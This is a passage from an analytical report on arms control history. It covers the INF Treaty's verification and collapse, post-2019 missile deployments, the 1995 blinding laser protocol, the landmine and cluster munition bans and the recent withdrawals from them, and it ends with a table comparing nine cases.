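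Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors outside a plant that had worked on the other's now-banned missiles. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still built the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors checked vehicles as they left and eventually used an X-ray machine to make sure no SS-20 was hidden inside an SS-25's canister. Because the ban was total, they didn't have to count missiles, and finding a single forbidden one would prove a violation.

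These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. The treaty also had a gap because it left sea- and air-launched missiles legal. Engineers often test such missiles from the ground, so the negotiators allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers at test sites. A country could use such a test to develop a banned truck-launched missile.

### The dispute over the 9M729

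The United States announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, and later identified the missile involved as a cruise missile called the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests looked permissible alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. American officials said Russia had by then deployed several battalions of the missile.

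NATO's other members endorsed the finding in December 2018, but the United States did not publish its test data. Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres and displayed a canister and launcher in January 2019, but the display could not establish the missile's range. Stronger public evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine and Reuters reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

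Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers are closely related to those that fire Tomahawks from ships. The United States replied that the land version lacked the equipment to fire them. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a Tomahawk from a ground-based launcher of the same family. The test showed that engineers could adapt such a launcher to fire Tomahawks from land, but not that the sites in Europe had broken the treaty.

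Russia's motives are uncertain because it denies the violation. Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat when the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty as such a case. President Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that the treaty barred only Russia and the United States from having these missiles, and listed six other countries that had them. He did not mention China, which had more than any of the six, so the complaint may have been aimed at least partly at Washington. The treaty also left the United States with an advantage, because its far stronger navy could still fire cruise missiles.

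### China outside the treaty

China had never been a party to the treaty and gained from it without giving anything up. About 160 of the SS-20s that the Soviet Union destroyed had been based in Asia to threaten China. China then built the world's largest force of land-based missiles in the range the treaty banned, mostly with conventional warheads, to hit airfields and ships if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that China's rocket force had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, and that about 95 percent would violate the treaty if China joined.

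In 1987 most of the missiles the treaty banned needed a nuclear warhead to be sure of destroying a target, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to spare. Thirty years later, guidance had improved enough for a conventional missile to close a runway. The treaty barred the United States from deploying such a missile on land, and its benefits in Europe did not reduce that disadvantage in Asia. As with missile defence after North Korea's rocket tests, a weapon that two rivals could do without had become more valuable to one of them against a third country.

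Inviting China to join the treaty would not have solved the problem. China would have lost most of its missiles, while the American ships and aircraft it wanted to keep at a distance would have kept theirs. China refused to join on such unequal terms.

Several American officials wanted to leave the INF Treaty because of China. John Bolton argued for withdrawal in a newspaper article in 2011, three years before the United States accused Russia of a violation. He was national security adviser when President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, and Trump mentioned China as well as Russia. On 3 August 2019, the day after the treaty ended, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to deploy conventional intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months.

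The military need was less clear. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking American officer, told senators in 2017 that the armed forces could meet all their current requirements within the treaty, because missiles aimed at targets in that range did not have to be launched from land. But land launchers are cheaper than warships, can stay close to a potential battlefield for months, and leave more room on ships for air-defence missiles.

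The evidence suggests that both Russia's violation and concern about China led the United States to withdraw. The Obama administration accused Russia of cheating but stayed in the treaty, so the violation alone did not force the United States out. But once Russia had deployed the banned missile, the United States was accepting a limit that Russia ignored, and few allies would defend the treaty as it stood. Concern about China made American officials less willing to repair it. Without that concern, the United States would have had more reason to keep pressing Russia to comply, but nothing in the public record suggests that Russia would have done so.

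### Deployments since 2019

After the treaty ended, Russia declared that it would not deploy land-based intermediate-range missiles in a region unless American ones appeared there first. NATO dismissed the moratorium because it believed the 9M729 was already in service, but the alliance did not plan to bring back its 1980s missiles. Gould (2021) reported in *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe* that NATO members were about to oppose land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, which did not rule out conventional ones.

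The main new American system is Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher that fires Tomahawks and a shorter-range missile. A battery can hold 16 missiles, while a single American destroyer has 90 or more launch tubes. The Army sent Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there afterward. In February 2026 the two countries announced plans for more launchers, over China's objections (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm*).

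Typhon first went to Japan for an exercise in September 2025, and China objected to that too (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). It returned a year later, and local defence officials said it would stay in storage at Kadena Air Base indefinitely (DeCamp, 2026, *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*). The mayor of Kadena called the plan "totally unacceptable". *Izvestia* reported that Moscow was planning military countermeasures to the launchers in Japan.

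The Biden administration had agreed to station Tomahawks and other long-range missiles in Germany from 2026, but the Trump administration cancelled the arrangement. Pentagon officials reportedly worried that the missiles would provoke Russia, according to ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026). In July 2026 Germany announced that it would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) cites internal documents that put the first delivery in 2031, two years later than planned.

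Russia first fired its new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, thought this was probably the first use in combat of a missile of this class, though it did not fly as far as such missiles can. The Oreshnik can carry up to six nuclear warheads, and Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, estimates that its range is probably about 3,500 kilometres. It derives from the RS-26. Russia had tested the RS-26 beyond 5,500 kilometres, so that it counted as a long-range missile outside the INF Treaty, and then tested it at about 2,000 kilometres.

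On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. That December Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border, as the Oreshnik's likely base. Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the brigade that operates the missile were in Belarus by September 2026 (Murdoch (2026), *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). A Belarusian official told RIA Novosti in October that the missile protected the western outpost of Russia's military alliance. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has begun using a longer-range version of the Iskander, a ballistic missile whose range it had kept below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold (Altman and Rogoway (2026),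 *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles*).

No agreement now limits any of these missiles. The day after the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that the meeting might become a starting point, but that he saw no grounds for saying formal talks would begin soon, either with Washington alone or with China included (Sputnik).

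## The ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995, delegates from 44 states agreed in Vienna to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States had opposed the ban until six weeks earlier. No army had such weapons in regular service, so campaigners often cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as the model for banning a weapon in advance.

A laser can destroy sight with little energy because the eye focuses the beam onto a small point on the retina, making the light about 100,000 times more intense. Doctors can't repair the damage, and looking through binoculars makes it worse because they gather more light.

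### From Sweden's proposal to the Vienna conference

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later talks, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

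The United States had been developing blinding lasers since the 1970s. In 1988 the Army's lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), they considered blinding more humane than the injuries from comparable weapons, and pointed out that many wounds last beyond the end of a war.

The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Engineers and eye specialists studied what the lasers could do, and doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. At the last meeting, government officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but most participants favoured a new treaty rule. Sweden then persuaded reluctant governments to leave room for the subject at a conference they had called to deal with landmines.

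By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban, and only the American delegation opposed having one at all. Its representative, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered its ZM-87 laser for sale at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Norinco claimed in its leaflet that the device could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the advertised range was two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye, up to five if the victim was looking through a telescopic sight, and ten for temporary blinding. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these two products helped the campaign because officials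 could no longer treat blinding lasers as a distant prospect.

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to prohibit deliberate blinding. Some officers had doubts too. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American force in Somalia that January, had refused to let his troops dazzle anyone with their experimental lasers.

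On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for its rifle-mounted laser. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and endorsed talks on a ban. On 5 October, as delegates in Vienna settled the wording of the protocol, Perry's deputy ordered the Army to end the programme.

### What the protocol forbids

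Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids the parties to transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires the parties to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, and Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate military use of lasers.

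| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Use and transfer forbidden, production and storage allowed |
| Rangefinder, which measures the distance to a target | Allowed, with precautions |
| Designator, which marks a target for a guided weapon | Allowed, with precautions |
| Dazzler, designed to blind temporarily | Allowed, with precautions |
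| Laser used against cameras, sights and other optical equipment | Allowed, even if it blinds someone incidentally |

The ICRC had wanted a much broader rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Britain and the United States feared that soldiers might face war-crimes charges if a rangefinder accidentally blinded someone. Britain said it would have to restrict its ordinary use of lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers being blinded than about soldiers being charged. The conference worked by consensus, so a few states could block any text, and it adopted the narrower version.

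The narrow wording left several gaps. A laser aimed at binoculars passes through the glass without damaging it and enters the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that this blinding is deliberate, so the exemption for incidental effects does not cover it, but Arkin reads the protocol as protecting only the naked eye. The protocol also defines blindness narrowly, as sight worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with such sight cannot see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. A soldier who lost one eye but kept good sight in the other would not count as blind.

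The boundary between a dazzler and a blinding weapon also depends on distance. By Norinco's own figures, a beam that dazzled someone ten kilometres away could injure them at two kilometres. Some laser specialists doubted that anyone could build a weapon that only dazzled, especially for use in daylight, when a beam bright enough to dazzle would probably also burn the retina.

### What armies wanted from lasers

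Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the American programmes and concluded that lasers designed to attack eyes and sights had very limited military use. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding any. A soldier firing a laser could not easily tell whether he had hit anything or how far he had missed. Smoke and dust weakened the beam. To blind a sniper, he apparently had to line up the laser exactly with the sniper's telescopic sight. American tanks and guided weapons could already destroy most of the same targets at long range.

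Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had a reason to play down the weapons' value. But Carnahan, a former US Air Force lawyer who rejected the ICRC's claim that blinding was already illegal, reached a similar view of the one weapon that the protocol bans. *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (1996) calls the military value of a rifle for blinding the naked eye "marginal at best". Military experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting had doubted that armies would issue such a rifle widely. It would add weight, cost and training, and soldiers would still need ordinary rifles, because a laser could not stop an enemy facing away.

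Carnahan valued other lasers far more. In one American simulation, a position defended by a laser brought down every attacking aircraft. After the pilots changed their tactics, they still lost two aircraft out of ten, roughly the loss rate that American bomber commanders had found intolerable in 1943. Britain had put a laser on warships in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots, but later withdrew it. Carnahan also thought lasers could disable the sights of tanks and snipers, and accepted that this would often injure the person looking through the sight.

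The US Marine Corps ranked a laser for use against enemy optics fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. The protocol allowed the Corps to pursue lasers for that purpose. Armies also kept laser rangefinders and designators. Perry called these "absolutely vital", and Human Rights Watch did not want them banned, since accurate weapons can spare civilians.

### Why governments agreed

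Negotiators exempted the laser uses that armies cared about, which left a narrow ban on a weapon of low military value. The St Petersburg delegates had similarly banned small explosive bullets in 1868 but left artillery shells alone. In a message in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), President Clinton told the Senate that blinding lasers "are not needed by our military forces". He was asking senators to approve the protocol, so his statement is weaker evidence than the doubts that experts had expressed in 1991.

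The weapon's low value does not explain why the United States changed its position in 1995, because that value did not change between January and September. Fear that the weapon would spread probably contributed to the change. The Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to turn commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. American troops relied heavily on optical equipment, and the Marine Corps warned that an enemy with adjustable lasers could deny them "the ability to look directly toward the enemy". Goggles block only certain wavelengths, so they would not protect soldiers against every laser. The United States therefore stood to lose more from the spread of blinding lasers than it could gain from having its own. Britain had been in the same position with Fulton's submarine bombs.

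When the Pentagon explained the cancellation of the Army's laser, it said it hoped to stop the proliferation of "a new and dangerous weapon". But the Marines had responded to the same danger by asking for a laser of their own. Fear that a weapon will spread can lead officials to arm as well as to hold back, and it favours restraint only if they think a ban will restrain others.

Horror at blindness gave the campaign much of its force. In 1994 the ICRC sent governments a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. American officials answered that it was better to be blind than dead. Human Rights Watch replied that soldiers would probably shoot the people they had blinded, so the lasers would not replace killing. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, later said that blinding made many people uneasy and that the Pentagon had found "no ascertainable military requirements"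 for it.

Lodal's remark does not show which reason mattered more. At the same conference, delegates reached agreement on blinding lasers, which had hurt hardly anyone, but deadlocked on landmines, which had already maimed very large numbers of people. Armies had relied on mines for decades but had never relied on lasers to blind people. This suggests that horror at a weapon persuades governments when they have little to give up.

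*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the strategies of the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It covers how campaigners described each weapon, whom they recruited and where they negotiated. The laser campaign had a simple message, that blinding is cruel, and the support of the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. The ICRC persuaded officials mostly with expert evidence and did not try to shame them in public.

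The landmine campaign was far larger, with more than a thousand organisations. It had to overturn a settled belief that mines were useful, and it won its treaty only after leaving the consensus talks. Several major military powers did not join. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomous weapons, by contrast, cause no characteristic injury and do not form a clear category, since almost any weapon could be made autonomous. They suggest that campaigners ask governments to keep human control over weapons, which would not require an agreed list of banned weapons.

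Rosert and Sauer do not try to rank the causes of success, and both of their finished cases ended in a ban. But the smaller campaign won over the United States, Russia and China, and the larger one did not, so campaign size cannot explain why the great powers accepted one ban and refused the other. Strategy better explains the timing. In the 1970s and 1980s, blinding lasers seemed too remote for most governments to bother with. If the Army had bought about 2,500 lasers as planned, it would have had equipment and trained soldiers to protect from a ban.

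### Whether the ban restrained anyone

The protocol's first article closely follows the policy Perry had announced three weeks before the conference opened. For the United States, the treaty recorded a decision it had already made. But the Pentagon made that decision as the conference approached and under pressure from Congress and Human Rights Watch, so the prospect of a treaty helped produce it.

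The cancelled rifle laser is the best evidence of restraint. In 1994 Army lawyers argued that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the laser, because its main purpose was to disable optical equipment. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect the programme. The final text also covered weapons with blinding as one of several functions. The government could still have claimed the exemption for lasers used against optics, but it gave the laser up. The loss was modest, because the device had failed its first field tests due to its 42-pound weight and had no settled tactics.

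The Army's lawyers were slower to accept the change. In November 1995 one of them wrote that the protocol banned only mass blinding and allowed soldiers to blind individuals. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. *Don't hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a letter in Military & Aerospace Electronics responding to a March 1997 article, still maintained that the 1988 opinion was American policy.

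Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its laser from the market, according to Doswald-Beck. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. China and Russia had both joined by the end of 1999, and the United States ratified it in 2009. There is no public evidence that any army has since used purpose-built blinding lasers on a large scale. This record is encouraging, though armies that saw little use for the weapon might have behaved the same way without a treaty.

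Nobody inspects for violations of the ban. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, noted that the agreement had no compliance provisions and had not stopped the American military from developing such lasers. The American lasers in Iraq were dazzlers, which troops used to stop drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) had warned that soldiers could easily use dazzlers to blind people on purpose, and that the spread of dazzlers might make the ban meaningless.

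Later disputes have mostly involved lasers that the protocol allows. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors near a disputed reef, and China said that its crew had used a hand-held device to measure distance and speed. To prove a breach of Article 1, an accuser would have to show that the laser's makers designed it to blind permanently, and a flash of light is not enough to prove that.

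Several armed forces have also developed high-energy lasers that burn drones and missiles. In 1995 Human Rights Watch left such lasers out of its proposed ban because it presumed they had no role against people. A stray beam or reflection can still damage eyes well beyond the intended target. The protocol requires users to take feasible precautions, but it does not limit the power of these lasers or the number a state may have.

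## Landmines and cluster munitions

Most of the world's governments renounced antipersonnel landmines in a 1997 treaty and cluster munitions in a 2008 treaty, although many armies still stocked these weapons. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some of the members closest to Russia decided they needed the weapons again, and between March 2025 and February 2026 five countries left one or both treaties.

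An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or trips its wire. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later, much as mines do.

### The Ottawa and Oslo conventions

After the consensus talks produced only modest limits on mines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997. The parties promised never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their mined land within ten. Antitank mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control stayed legal.

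Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions after Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon in 2006. Governments signed the resulting convention in Oslo in December 2008. Its definition of cluster munitions excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy, seeks out a single target and can disable itself. Germany, France and Sweden had shells of this kind and could keep them.

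Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines. *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, by Davis, Brockmann and colleagues, records that members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. The bans also reduced production and trade outside the treaties. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* reports that by the late 2010s, 41 of the more than 50 countries that had once made landmines had stopped, as had 18 of the 34 that had made cluster munitions. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016.

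The states that stayed out include several pairs of hostile neighbours, such as the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. A few rivals joined together, including Greece and Turkey, which completed their ratification of the mine ban on the same day in 2003, so neither had to disarm before the other.

Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaigners, counted about 25 people a day killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about nine a day in 2013. The ban explains only part of this fall, since several long wars ended in those years. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, or 19 a day. Half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

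### The argument that mines had little military use

*Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study by the retired British brigadier Patrick Blagden that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 1996, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. A minefield holds up an enemy only while soldiers watch it and can fire into it. Armies under pressure often failed to map the mines they laid, and then lost their own men to them. Fifteen retired senior American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton that a ban would not weaken American forces.

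The Red Cross wanted a ban, but its study is better evidence than a later judgement because it predates the treaty and rests partly on soldiers' experience. However, it tested whether mines decided the outcome of wars, a severe test that few small weapons would pass. Mines are meant to delay attackers, guard positions and stop engineers from clearing antitank mines by hand, and they can be useful for these purposes without deciding a war.

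The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted mines, above all for Korea. Seoul is only about 40 kilometres from the border, so American and South Korean troops would have little ground to give up while they waited for reinforcements. But James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American troops in Korea, thought the mines would get in the way of a counterattack. At the final negotiations, in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and another for antipersonnel mines packed together with antitank mines. The conference refused both, and Clinton did not sign the treaty.

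In 2014 President Obama gave up American use of antipersonnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. The United States accepted most of the ban without joining it, and kept the weapon where its commanders valued it most. His successors loosened that policy and later restored it.

Most European members of the Mine Ban Treaty had no enemy army on their borders in 1997. Finland, which shares a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, did not join until 2012. Poland joined the same year, and they were the last two European Union countries to do so.

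### Mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine

In the summer of 2023, Ukrainian brigades attacking in the south ran into Russian minefields that were kilometres deep in places. Russian artillery and helicopters fired on the vehicles that stopped there, and the offensive gained little ground. These minefields met Blagden's condition, because Russian troops watched them and covered them with fire. But the mines that stopped the vehicles were mostly antitank mines, which the Ottawa treaty allows. Antipersonnel mines made it more dangerous for engineers to clear a path on foot, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay they caused.

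Davis and colleagues attribute most of the documented use of antipersonnel mines in Ukraine to Russia. Ukraine, a party to the treaty banning these mines, still had some three million Soviet-made ones that it had failed to destroy by its deadline. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that rockets had scattered such mines around the city of Izium while Russian troops held it. More recently, Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines, according to ABC News.

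In November 2024 the United States decided to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines with battery-powered fuses that stop working within weeks. Defence secretary Lloyd Austin explained that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles. Antitank mines do little against foot soldiers, so the change of tactics made the banned antipersonnel mines more useful.

Russia and Ukraine both fired cluster munitions extensively. The United States sent Ukraine at least seven shipments of them between July 2023 and October 2024, ThePrint reports, and some apparently passed through Germany, which is a party to the treaty banning them. President Biden said Ukraine was running out of ammunition. Cluster munitions were more valuable to Ukraine because ordinary artillery shells, the nearest substitute, were scarce. The United States had large stocks of cluster shells that its own forces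 had largely stopped using.

In 2025 cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Production has increased again in countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, and North Korean cluster munitions were found in Ukraine the same year. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

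### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It had never made or used the weapon, and it cited changed security needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to James Madison University's *Lithuania's Departure from CCM Sparks Concern* (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the treaty.

Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban as well. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland followed in April.

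| Country | Joined the mine ban | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

A member can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully leave during the war. It announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025 and then notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker presenting that year's Landmine Monitor pointed out that the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and forbids unilateral exemptions. Canada and the United Nations also reject the suspension.

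The wartime rule was supposed to keep states from dropping the ban when mines become most tempting, but it did not work in Ukraine's case. It also gives any member that expects an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace.

Finland shows most clearly why the weapon's value changed. Its army wants a million antipersonnel mines, some fixed to trees with tripwires and others laid on or under the ground. They are the same two types it had before 2012, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), so new technology cannot explain the decision to leave the treaty. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said one reason was what Ukrainians had reported about the effects of mines. The other was the threat from Russia, whose war the Finnish government says has profoundly changed Finland's security environment.

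Mines mainly help the defender, and an army does not need its own mines to cancel out an enemy's. Finland's reasoning therefore differs from that of a state that wants a weapon because its enemy has it. Finland would have reason to want mines against a large Russian army even if Russia had none, so Russian membership of the treaty would not by itself have removed Finland's motive to leave.

Rearming will take much longer than the six months' notice. Finland destroyed its old mines after it joined the treaty, and it now has few foreign suppliers because most of its partners are still members. It plans to spend about €100 million, roughly €100 a mine, and hopes Finnish companies will start production in 2028. Poland also plans to make mines, and its prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the country's borders within 48 hours if a threat appears (Counter-IED Report).

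### Members that left and members that stayed

Withdrawals should cluster along Russia's borders if exposure to a Russian attack caused them, but should come from many regions if governments in general had lost confidence in these bans. The table shows how many members each treaty had just before its first withdrawal took effect.

| | Mine ban | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a land border with Russia | 8 | 2 |
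| Of these, left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |
| Of these, suspended | Ukraine | None |
| Of these, stayed | Norway, Belarus | Norway |
| Other members | 158 | 110 |
| Of these, left | None | None |

The pattern strongly supports exposure to Russia as the explanation for the withdrawals. As Russia's ally, Belarus has no reason to fear a Russian invasion, so Norway is the only exposed member that kept to both treaties. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weaker commitments would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway also risks less by staying, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north. Leaving would also damage its reputation more, because it hosted negotiations on both bans.

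States facing a military threat did not always leave the mine ban, and those that did took years to decide. Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014, but none of the five departing states announced that it would leave until more than three years after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Four of them acted together, which probably made it easier for each to face criticism. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025 and stayed in the treaty, although Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines. Landmine Monitor found evidence of mine use there but could not confirm who was responsible.

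Most of the other 158 members face no likely invasion by land, so they give up little by staying in the ban. Their continued membership therefore does not show how strongly the ban would hold under pressure.

### How much the bans still restrain

Defenders of the mine ban point out that it still has 162 members, about four-fifths of the world's countries. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in May 2026 despite its repeated wars with Israel. Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions treaty six months after Lithuania left, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025).

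Much of the benefit comes from clearing land, which continues whether or not Finland and Poland buy mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, and in March 2026 Croatia became the latest to declare that it had cleared all its known minefields. Clearance depends on funding, and an American freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted the clearance of cluster bomblets, notably in South-East Asia (Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026)). The area cleared of mines fell in 2025, but MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) reports that teams cleared more land of cluster munitions that year than in any earlier year.

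The withdrawals have not yet added to the casualties. Finland says it will lay no live mines in peacetime and will record where it lays them in wartime, so that its soldiers can remove them afterwards. Critics answer that mines left in the ground often endanger civilians for decades after a war. Finland's worst mine accidents happened in Lapland after the Second World War.

Campaigners worry more about the example the withdrawals set. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, an editor of Landmine Monitor, said that a few states had taken steps that "concretely threaten" the health of the convention (The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025)). No other member has followed the five states that left. But more governments are using mines than in the late 2010s, when the monitors found new use by only two states in a year, Myanmar and North Korea. In 2026 they also named Russia, Ukraine and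 Iran. Of these five users, only Ukraine had ever joined the ban.

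## Does the record show that military value decides?

Five countries left the mine ban or the cluster munitions ban once they had more use for the weapons, which fits the claim that military value decides what states will give up. But the claim is circular if historians judge a weapon's value by whether the agreement lasted. A fair test has to separate how useful governments thought the weapon was when they signed from what they learned later.

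### The nine cases compared

The table makes this comparison for the nine cases. Three cases have more than one row because they cover weapons or agreements with different histories.

| Weapon | Value as judged at signing | Value as it later proved | Form of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Low for most armies, high for Britain | Low, as substitutes arrived | Use ban | Britain joined in 1907; armies have largely complied |
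| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Low at the time, future unknown | Very high, once aircraft improved | Five-year use ban | Lapsed in 1905; renewal had almost no effect |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | High against unprotected troops, then cancelling | Use ban | Collapsed in the First World War |
| Battleships, 1922 | High, but cancelling | Lower, as aircraft carriers overtook them | Limitation | Lasted until Japan left in 1936 |
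| Gas, 1925 and 1993 | Cancelling between equals | Unchanged | Use ban, then abolition | Mostly held; some states gassed opponents who could not reply |
| Submarines against merchant ships, 1930–36 | High for weaker navies, low for Britain | High for any navy attacking trade | Rules on use | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Very high | Very high | Proposed abolition | No agreement |
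| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | Still uncertain | Abolition | The United States complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Cancelling, though some Americans hoped to win the race | Useful against small arsenals | Limitation | Lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
| Strategic nuclear weapons, 1972–2010 | Very high, but lower for each extra warhead | Unchanged | Limitation | Largely held; the last treaty expired in 2026 |
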